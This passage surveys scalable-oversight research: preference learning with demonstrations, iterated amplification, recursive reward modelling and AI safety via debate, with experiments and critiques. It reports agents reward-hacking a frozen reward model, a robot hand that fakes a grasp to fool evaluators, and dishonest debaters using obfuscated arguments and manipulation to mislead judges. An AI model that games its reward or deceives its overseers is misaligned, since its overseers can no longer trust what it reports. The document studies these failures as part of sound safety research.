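The new team wanted to fix two weaknesses of comparisons, and demonstrations help with both. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth preferring, which leaves the person with no useful comparison to make. Each comparison also conveys very little information, so a person can supply only a few hundred bits an hour.

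The team had recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari games, with three to nine episodes of each. The agent first learned to imitate the tester. A judge, simulated in most runs, then compared clips of the agent's play, the reward model trained on the judge's choices, and the usual cycle of training and comparison began. In some runs the program generated extra comparisons by pairing the agent's early clips with the tester's and assuming that the tester's were better. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps.

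Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They helped most in games that require a lot of exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where comparisons alone produced no progress.

Ibarz and colleagues reported that their agent was superhuman at *Pong* and *Enduro*, but they compared it with a tester who was not strong at either game. The tester lost at *Pong* by an average of 8 points, while the agent won by 19. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored about 3,000 and the tester about 33,000.

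#### Exploiting a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from a successful run, froze it so that it stopped learning, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better than the original method in any game, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. As training went on, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

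This was reward hacking of the learned reward. The frozen model matched the true score fairly well over long stretches of play but less well from moment to moment, and in some games the agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. The original agent had not settled into these loopholes, because as soon as it began to use one, new comparisons led to a lower reward for that behaviour. The new agent took a different path through the game and found loopholes that the earlier comparisons had not corrected.

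Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, and concluded that continued feedback effectively prevented it in Atari games. This agrees with the *Pong* rallies and strengthens the case for keeping a person involved throughout training. But the evidence comes mostly from a simulated judge that always had access to the true score, so it never rated exploiting a loophole as good play.

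#### When the judges want something else

Human judges gave worse results than the simulated judge in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*, and better results only in *BeamRider*. This was partly because the contractors mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of pairs, which made little difference in most games but made results considerably worse in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The contractors' preferences also differed from the games' scoring. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to collect an easy hit when play restarted. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked the agent down for dying, which the game does not punish, and the agent became passive. They also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which was meant to help but trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour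 that led nowhere.

More comparisons from the same people might not have corrected these faults, because the reward model was learning what the contractors' answers implied. In *Enduro* and on the Ant robot, people's same habit of rewarding partial progress had worked better than the official reward. Whether the habit helps or does harm depends on how well people know which steps lead to success.

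### The need for a competent judge

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the algorithm is only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct, and gave an example of this problem. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators preferred these clips because they were watching a flat image and could not judge depth.

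The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. More feedback would not have been enough, because the evaluators had been approving the wrong behaviour. The fix worked because someone noticed the trick and the researchers knew what a real grasp looked like.

Amodei told Wiblin a few weeks after publication that the method by no means solved all safety problems, and that one remaining problem was AI systems tricking people. Christiano had expected simple versions of the approach to run into trouble, and perhaps be unworkable, because the consequences of an action are often hard to evaluate. A person can see in two seconds whether a robot has landed a backflip, but when judging a long proof or an economic policy, they may reward whatever merely looks better, as the user does in Christiano's party-planning example.

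## Iterated amplification: training on answers assembled from easier questions

For some jobs, no person can tell which of two results is better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave the examples of protecting a large computer network and designing a transit system. Waiting ten years to see how a city's new transit system turned out would be far too slow for training.

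In October 2018 Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from the model they are training. The model learns from those answers and becomes a better assistant, so the person can then answer harder questions.

### One round of training

Suppose a person has to decide which of two transit designs is better. The person asks the model smaller questions, such as which design would serve more people's needs, what each would cost and what might go wrong, and uses the replies to decide. Training then adjusts the model to give the person's final answer directly when asked the original question.

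The person has to make value judgements when combining the replies, for example about how to weigh a cost today against a cost in 20 years. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn these judgements as it became more skilled.

*H* is the human, *X* is the model, and Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*) is the two working together. *H* asks a fixed number of subquestions one after another, a separate copy of *X* answers each, and *H* writes the final answer. At first *X* replies at random, so *H* is effectively working alone. *X* then learns to copy the simple answers that *H* can give unaided. With *X* supplying those, *H* can answer slightly harder questions, which *X* learns to answer in turn.

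A person could not do this for every training question, so the method has four processes running at once:

1. The person answers some questions with *X*'s help, and the program records every subquestion and answer.
2. A second model, *H′*, learns to predict the person's choices.
3. *H′* takes the person's place and answers many more questions with *X*'s help.
4. *X* trains on the questions and final answers from the third process.

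*H′* should need much less data than *X*, because it learns only how to split questions and combine answers. It has to keep learning throughout training, since the replies it receives change as *X* improves.

The person does not have to read everything the question is about. If the question is about a hundred-page design document, *X* processes the whole document while the person looks at small parts of it. Splitting the question repeatedly should eventually produce questions about isolated facts.

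### Why the answers settle

Amplification is an operator, meaning that it turns one way of answering questions into another. If training worked perfectly, each round would give

$$X_{n+1} = \text{Amplify}^H(X_n)$$

and the model would stop changing once it reached a fixed point, a model *X*\* for which

$$X^* = \text{Amplify}^H(X^*)$$

At that point the person and the model together give the same answers as the model alone, so the model has nothing left to learn from the person.

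The model approaches this point from the bottom up. Its answers to questions the person can answer alone settle first, because the person's answers to those don't depend on the model's replies. Its answers to questions that depend only on those settle next, and so on. This reasoning assumes that the person is consistent and that splitting a question always leads eventually to questions the person can answer unaided.

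*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described the fixed point as an enormous tree of people, where each person answers a question by consulting others, who consult others in turn. Christiano called it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A real model could only approximate the tree, because matching it would take unlimited data, computing time and model size. Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, argued that the tree's safety depends on who the people in it are and how they answer.

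DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero and a closely related method called Expert Iteration improve in much the same way as amplification. A neural network suggests promising moves, a search program looks ahead to find better ones, and the network trains to suggest the moves that the search found. In amplification, a person splitting questions and combining the answers takes the place of the search. The rules of Go determine who won, so lost games can correct mistakes the network has learned to make. Amplification has no such outside reward, so the only standard for a good answer is the way the person splits questions and combines the answers.

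### A worked example

One of the tasks in the 2018 experiments resembles a children's puzzle. Imagine 64 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of a box, with every number used once. The question is where someone ends up if they start at box *x* and follow *k* slips. In mathematical terms the slips define a permutation σ, and the answer is σ<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*). The person can open a box to see one step, and splits longer journeys in half:

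$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

To find where 13 steps from box 5 lead, the person first asks the model where six steps from box 5 lead. Suppose the model replies "box 40". The person then asks where six steps from box 40 lead, and the model replies "box 17". For the last step, the person opens box 17 and finds the number 22, which is the answer. Training then teaches the model to reply "22" when someone asks where 13 steps from box 5 lead.

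This works only if the model can already go six steps. The model first learns journeys of two and three steps, which the person can complete just by opening boxes. Those make journeys of four to seven steps possible, then eight to 15, and so on. After *n* rounds the model can handle up to 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> − 1 steps, so five rounds are enough for 63, the longest journey in the experiment. (In practice the rounds overlap.)

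Each round adds one level to the tree of people that the model is imitating. For 63 steps, the full tree would contain 31 people, who would open 63 boxes between them. In training, the person splits a question only once and the model answers the smaller questions, so nobody ever builds the full tree. The trained model may also reach the same answers by a quite different method than halving.

### The experiments of 2018

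Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks of this kind. The other four were finding the value of a variable defined by other variables, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network of one-way links, and finding which labelled group a point belonged to. The problems started at size 8 and grew to 64 as the model became accurate.

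The experiments used a hand-written program instead of a person to split the questions and combine the replies. The program could also look up basic facts, such as the contents of one box, that were guaranteed to be correct. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the right answers by ordinary supervised learning.

Amplification learned all five tasks, needing at most modestly more training steps than supervised learning. It also took about twice as much computation per question, because producing each answer to train on meant calling *X* and *H′* between three and ten times. The researchers had not expected to beat supervised learning, but they achieved their goal of nearly matching it without giving the model the right answers.

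The hand-written program answered between 6,000 requests, for the variables task, and 24,000, for the distances task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. If people had to supply the examples, this would mean much less work for them, but the rules for splitting questions in these tasks were short and exact. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, since imitating how a person splits a policy question might require a good language model.

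In the distance task, the program asked the model for the first stop on the route, got a second suggestion either from the model or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and kept whichever seemed closer to the destination. Amplification can therefore work by gradually improving a guess, without dividing the problem into separate parts. This may be closer to how people handle questions that have no obvious way to be divided.

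The experiments showed that this kind of training can be stable without an outside reward. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break interesting real questions into easier ones, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. None of the questions was in ordinary language. The experiments did not test safety either, because deception would not benefit a model that answers questions about permutations.

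The method can be useful on real problems only if people can split hard questions into parts they can handle, mistakes in the parts do not build up, and the model stays aligned from one round to the next.

Christiano and colleagues defended the splitting assumption by arguing that copies of the model need not work together efficiently. If ten copies do 10 percent better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, and human organisations often outperform individuals despite internal politics, which the copies don't have. This is a good reason to think amplification could get started, but the advantage of working together might shrink to nothing after a few rounds.

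### Yudkowsky's challenge

Before the experiments came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that the scheme could not work as it stood. He wrote his objections that March and published them with Christiano's replies inserted.

Yudkowsky objected that good parts do not necessarily make a good whole. In the version he had discussed with Christiano, each worker in the tree thinks for at most a day and nobody sees the overall picture. Yudkowsky imagined workers who can learn algebra in a day but not calculus, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks. He argued that if they can't, the system is too weak to be useful, and if they can, the understanding must lie in the pattern of messages between them, where no worker can tell whether the result does good or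 harm.

He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. Those replies might include an order for a meal, but the person doesn't choose the meal. Similarly, kind and honest workers could end up running an AI that isn't kind or honest.

Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts can be misaligned. But he thought the misalignment has to come from a process in the system that is optimising for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, he answered that removing it was his goal. The plan is coherent, but it depends on people being able to split difficult thinking into steps they understand,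 which Yudkowsky doubted.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that amplification has no outside reward. A Go-playing network might choose somewhat better moves the longer it runs, up to a limit. Training new networks to reproduce the results of longer and longer runs would not get past that limit, because nothing in the process checks whether they are winning. Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thought this was enough, because people would eventually reach good enough answers.

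The hardest objection to answer concerns imitation. Yudkowsky's main interest in the scheme was that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. Ordinary training doesn't offer this assurance, because a developer can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals.

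But exact imitation is extremely hard. Yudkowsky argued that copying a great Go player's style well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating that player. A machine that could imitate people exactly would already be a superintelligence, and its builders would first need some other way to align it. A rougher imitation would be easier to build, but it might hide anything a human inspector would miss.

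Christiano replied that he neither expected nor relied on perfect imitation. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer, made by amplification, could inspect a weaker model's reasoning and recognise harmful plans. He also wanted techniques for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. Neither existed yet, and he wrote that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed". On this point Yudkowsky was right about the scheme as it stood. Amplification could supply answers to train on, but making the trained model safe depended on other research problems that were still unsolved.

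The two men agreed that a very slow method would be useless. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make a method unusable, because an aligned system has to compete with unaligned ones. The later experiments only doubled the computation, but they were on toy problems.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned AGI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because he considered it a rare achievement to address any alignment difficulty directly. Christiano thought most of the same difficulties would also affect agent foundations research, and he considered it much more promising to work on them directly.

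### Splitting up the judging

Later in 2018, DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* applied a similar idea to judging work instead of producing it. In recursive reward modelling, a user trains an agent, *A*₁, from their own feedback, much as in the preferences paper. *A*₁ then helps the user judge the work of a second agent, *A*₂, which helps the user judge the work of *A*₃, and so on.

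A user training an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, would have to read a whole book to give one piece of feedback. A helper could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the helper on them separately. The DeepMind researchers described the method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

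It relies on work being easier to judge than to do. This is often true, but checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it. The researchers suggested also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

The user also has to divide the judging without leaving anything out. If nobody assesses the novel's dialogue, the agent may do anything with it. The researchers proposed having one agent list the aspects to assess and another look for omissions. They did not know whether small mistakes by one agent would cause larger mistakes in the next, or whether the process could correct itself.

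Recursive reward modelling trains each agent to win approval rather than to imitate a person. It therefore loses the advantage that attracted Yudkowsky to amplification and brings back the risk of agents manipulating their judges. Amplification may face the same risk in practice, since Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would also need a learned reward.

### Splitting questions among people

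Christiano hoped experiments would settle the disagreement about splitting up work. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each might match a single scientist working for a year, but was much more doubtful about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, since nobody can absorb much of a research field in that time. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that a group can divide up the knowledge as well as the work, with different people keeping track of different parts of a theory.

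He also seems to have been the commenter who expected good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about them two years later, he said progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

The research organisation Ought (2020) ran one of the more careful tests. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges then assessed one step at a time without seeing the rest of the argument, and the claim passed only if every step did.

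Judges who saw only the claim were right about 55 percent of the 49 claims, which is close to guessing. Accuracy rose to 65 percent with quotations and 69 percent with both quotations and smaller claims. With both, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

These figures probably make the results look better than they were, because the researchers chose the passing marks afterwards, separately for each version. With other passing marks, the fullest version's accuracy was between 55 and 67 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results did not show whether the extra layer of claims helped.

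The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one case, quotations that called a film's characters kids and brats seemed to support the false claim that the film was about high-school activists. The rest of the review suggested that the characters were adults, but no short quotation made this clear. In other cases, the judges failed to notice that crucial evidence was missing. Some true claims failed because a reviewer had conveyed an opinion through a whole paragraph and no single sentence expressed it.

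Ought hoped that larger trees and better instructions would help. The experiment was also easier than amplification in one respect, because the experts who split the questions had read the entire review. It did not test whether someone can usefully split a question that is too hard for them to answer.

### Splitting questions among models

Language models later made such tests much easier to run. EleutherAI, a research group, gave nested arithmetic problems to OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. Splitting the problems into steps worked far better than asking for the answer directly, but accuracy still fell from 66 percent with one level of nesting to 39 percent with two and 17 percent with three. When the model was asked directly, accuracy fell from 15 percent to less than 2 percent.

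But every step has to be right, and a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. The 2018 experiments had shown a milder version of this problem in the permutation task, where accuracy at each level was slightly lower than at the level below.

Checking each step can solve this problem for some tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers used 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves, and their system finished the puzzle without an error. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model, discarded replies with signs of confusion such as bad formatting,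 and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other.

If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of getting through all the moves. Requiring a lead of four takes little extra computation and raises the chance to about 99 percent.

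This is strong evidence that errors do not have to build up, provided that the votes are largely independent and the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If most copies of a model share a misconception, voting will not correct it. Meyerson and colleagues also took the division into steps as given, which is obvious for the Towers of Hanoi. They left open how a system might find a good division for a task such as a transit plan, where finding one is most of the difficulty.

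Splitting a question into easier ones is not always worthwhile. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several approaches on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model that reasoned through each problem in one go got 93.2 percent right. Planning subtasks and carrying them out separately got 92.3 percent right and used about six times as much text. The model could already solve most of these problems in one attempt, so the results are limited evidence about amplification, which is meant for questions too hard to answer that way.

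Researchers still treat the splitting assumption as unproven. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that some tasks do not divide cleanly and that subtasks can lose their context, as happened with Ought's film reviews. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that such methods give AI systems extra intermediate tasks, which may be harder for them than the original. It recommends theoretical work on when human judgement will extend correctly to situations people cannot understand directly.

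*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people will struggle to split very complex tasks into pieces. It proposes training a stronger AI to do this, so that a system of roughly human ability can judge the pieces. This would remove one of the main limits on amplification, but people would have to trust the AI that does the splitting. If that AI left out an important consideration, a judge who saw only the pieces might never notice.

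## Debate: two systems argue and a human judges

Debate uses a second AI system to point out what the first one left out or got wrong. In May 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two systems argue over a question in front of a person who may know far less than either of them. The person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The three researchers arrived at the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

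"AI safety via debate" describes levels of difficulty in supervising a system. Sometimes a person can show the system what to do, such as how to pick up a block. Sometimes the person can't do the task but can recognise success, as with the backflip in the preferences paper. In harder cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to spot. Another system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply. Debate lets the two systems keep responding to each other until the person can decide.

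### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each system states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which system wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

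Only one system can win the debate, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies. If both could be rewarded for honesty, the reward would in practice go to systems that sounded honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty that a program can apply. The two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

Unlike in a school debating contest, neither system has to defend an assigned position. A system can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's arguments, even if the others are sound. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to reward a system for admitting ignorance if it could show why the question was hard to answer.

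One network can play both sides. This method, called self-play, had already produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. People would not have to judge every debate, because a reward model could judge in their place. After training, users would need only the answer from step 2.

The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They thought the claim needed to be tested by experiment and might hold in some settings but not others.

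### How one line of argument can stand for many

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers "Alaska" and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may be certain but wrong after each statement, so the debate continues until one system has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

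The full case for either destination is a tree in which every claim branches into possible objections and every objection into possible replies, covering beaches, temperatures, prices and every other place the traveller might go. The judge sees only one path through this tree, but that can be enough because Bob chose the path. If Alaska had a worse weakness than being less attractive than Bali, Bob should have raised that instead. So when a strong opponent attacks an answer at its weakest point and fails, the judge also has evidence about the rest of the tree.

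Irving and colleagues compared debate to Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, but an amateur can watch two professionals play one game, count the score and get some idea of who is stronger.

The reasoning works only if both debaters can find the best objections and don't change their answers. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. People in a real discussion learn from each other and change their minds, but the example describes systems at the end of training, when each opens with its best answer.

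### What debate could achieve in theory

To find out how much a weak judge could settle this way, Irving and colleagues turned to complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the person with a fast but limited computer program. Three classes of problem matter here, and "reasonable" in each means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length:

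- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a reasonable time, even if finding one is slow. Checking a completed sudoku grid, for example, is much easier than filling it in.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a Go-like game with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly.

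A judge working alone can answer questions in P, and a judge who checks one system's solutions can answer questions in NP. *AI safety via debate* includes a theorem that the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more.

The proof rests on a textbook result that any yes-or-no question *q* in PSPACE can be rewritten in the form

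$$\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, there is a statement *x*₀ such that, for any reply *x*₁, there is a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the fast program *H* takes the whole exchange as input and outputs "yes". This describes a debate in which Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ ("there is") and Bob chooses those marked ∀ ("for every"). If both play optimally, Alice wins when the true answer is yes and Bob wins when it is no. The judge only has to run *H* once, on the finished transcript.

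A debate over a count of prime numbers shows how little the judge may have to do. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is false. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a false count, and Alice must then split that half and give a count for each part.

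| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 1–8: 4, 9–16: 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 9–12: 1, 13–16: 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 13–14: 1, 15–16: 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15: 1, 16: 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge does a few additions and then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere in the range, but Bob would have picked whichever half contained it. Each split halves the range, so a range of a million numbers would take only about 20 splits. If Alice had given the true count at the start, Bob would have had no half with a false count to pick.

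Bob's job is much harder than the judge's because Bob has to know the true counts to tell which half is false. The theorem addresses this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, and it also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as only analogies because they did not expect any practical learning system to solve everything in PSPACE. The results still gave them hope that a weak judge need not limit how capable a safely trained system can become.

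### A test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not hold a serious argument, so the one experiment that Irving and colleagues reported used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from a few random pixels of the pen stroke, which it did correctly 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

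In the debate, an honest player named the correct digit and a liar named a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the stroke, and the judge chose the digit that looked more likely of the two. Accuracy rose to 88.9 percent with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four.

The judge's choice between two digits was harder than it sounds, because the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for every image and the liar won if any of them fooled the judge. Much of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one digit in advance. When the liar did not have to do so and won if the judge picked any wrong digit, the honest player won 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

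The debaters' moves came from a search program rather than a trained model. The program chose each pixel by trying 10,000 continuations and using the judge to score them. This approximates perfect play, but it doesn't show whether debaters could learn to play that well through training. Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, probably because the honest debater could not reveal the blank pixels where the rest of the 8 should have been.

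The experiment shows that two opponents choosing the evidence can help a judge who sees only a small part of what they see. It is not much of a guide to human judges, because the players could not misreport a pixel, flatter the judge or repeat the same arguments endlessly, and the judge had no opinions to defend. To test debate with people, Irving and colleagues built a website where two players argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal one pixel. If Alice said that a spot was a cat's green eye, Bob might say it was a blade of grass, and Alice could answer that grass would also be green above and below the spot. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

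Irving and Amanda Askell argued for such work at greater length in the essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They proposed experiments in which people would play both the debaters and the judge, so that researchers could study human judgement without waiting for better language models.

### Why its inventors thought debate might fail

Much of *AI safety via debate* discusses how debate could fail. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a system that opens with a popular falsehood might be impossible to beat. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, or training people to judge, but they did not know whether any of this would be enough.

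The judge might also fail to understand the debate. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the systems could narrow their disagreement to one small inference, but the judge might not know what the words in it meant. In a debate of a hundred statements, a person might follow any three in a row but not the whole argument. And some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence together, while a debate follows only one line of argument.

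Training might go wrong even if honesty is the best strategy. Both systems could become honest, forget how to refute lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a version that starts lying again. Developers may also prefer systems trained in other ways if arguing well takes up capacity that could have gone toward finding better answers.

The most obvious worry about debate is that it trains a very capable system to be convincing. Irving and colleagues admitted that this sounded dangerous and that their attempts to remove the danger seemed to make the method worse. They pointed out that ordinary RL agents can also learn to fool their reward functions, which is true but shows only that other methods share the problem. Their main protection was the opposing system, which could win by exposing a misleading statement. They also wanted statements to be short, to limit how much any one of them could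 manipulate the judge.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), working at Oxford, built a simple mathematical model of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They argued that even this model captured debaters' incentives to confuse the judge or to stall to avoid losing.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described the first serious tests with people, who played all the parts in debates about physics questions. One debater had to defend a wrong answer. The dishonest side could win by trickery, and by 2020 Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules several times to prevent it.

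Some debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the researchers made both sides set out explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Others made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy for AI debaters was cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the system that made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it cannot adjust its answer accordingly.

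When debaters gave probabilities, Barnes and Christiano scored them on how good those probabilities were instead of on how often they won. Counting wins would reward overconfidence. If the true chance of something is 98 percent and a dishonest debater says 99.99 percent, the dishonest debater will look more accurate 98 percent of the time.

They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many steps, nearly all of them true, so that neither side knows where the mistake is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

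Barnes and Christiano gave a simplified example based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can say that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't reliably know which one to attack without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof behind the quick tests has an error somewhere.

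A judge could probably see through this trick, since testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics debates were more worrying because, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and it would look just like an honest one. To build an obfuscated argument, the liar picks a related claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The liar argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim the same way. After enough rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

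This removes an advantage Bob had in the prime-counting game, where he always knew which half was false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on a debate only if the argument is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They believed many important decisions rest on neither kind of argument. An expert may be right to feel 90 percent sure of something but unable to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step. They thought amplification might have the same limitation.

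### Repairing the theory

Later theoretical work tried to remove the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a game that an honest debater can win with little more effort than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out every step of the reasoning, the other points to one step, and the judge rules on that step alone. Because every step is written out, a flaw cannot stay hidden in an unstated part of the argument. If people's answers are consistent, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

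If people's answers vary, the debaters have to predict how they vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she judges its method to be flawed. She must estimate what share of people would agree, say three in four. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if roughly three in four of them find the flaw. The guarantee is most useful when small changes in people's answers cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion.

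This version of debate is much less ambitious than the original. Alice must be able to write out the whole argument, and a person with enough time must in principle be able to check all of it. The 2018 version was attractive because a short debate could stand for a tree of arguments far too large for anyone to write out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting up claims but changed Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

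If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and he wins because Alice cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. In a review of computer code, for example, Bob may suspect a bug without knowing where it is. Alice must then supply enough tests to make it likely that the program works, even if no single test is conclusive. Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, not exponentially more.

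In return, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not have a large effect on the main one. If the only arguments Alice can find for a true answer are unstable, the judge will reject the answer. This makes the method less useful but does not help a liar. The original version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

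How much of a debate a judge needs to read is a separate question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge can get by with a number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question. One debater writes out a whole calculation and the other points to a step that looks wrong. The judge reads where that step is, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation of *s* steps this takes at most

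$$\log_2 s + 3$$

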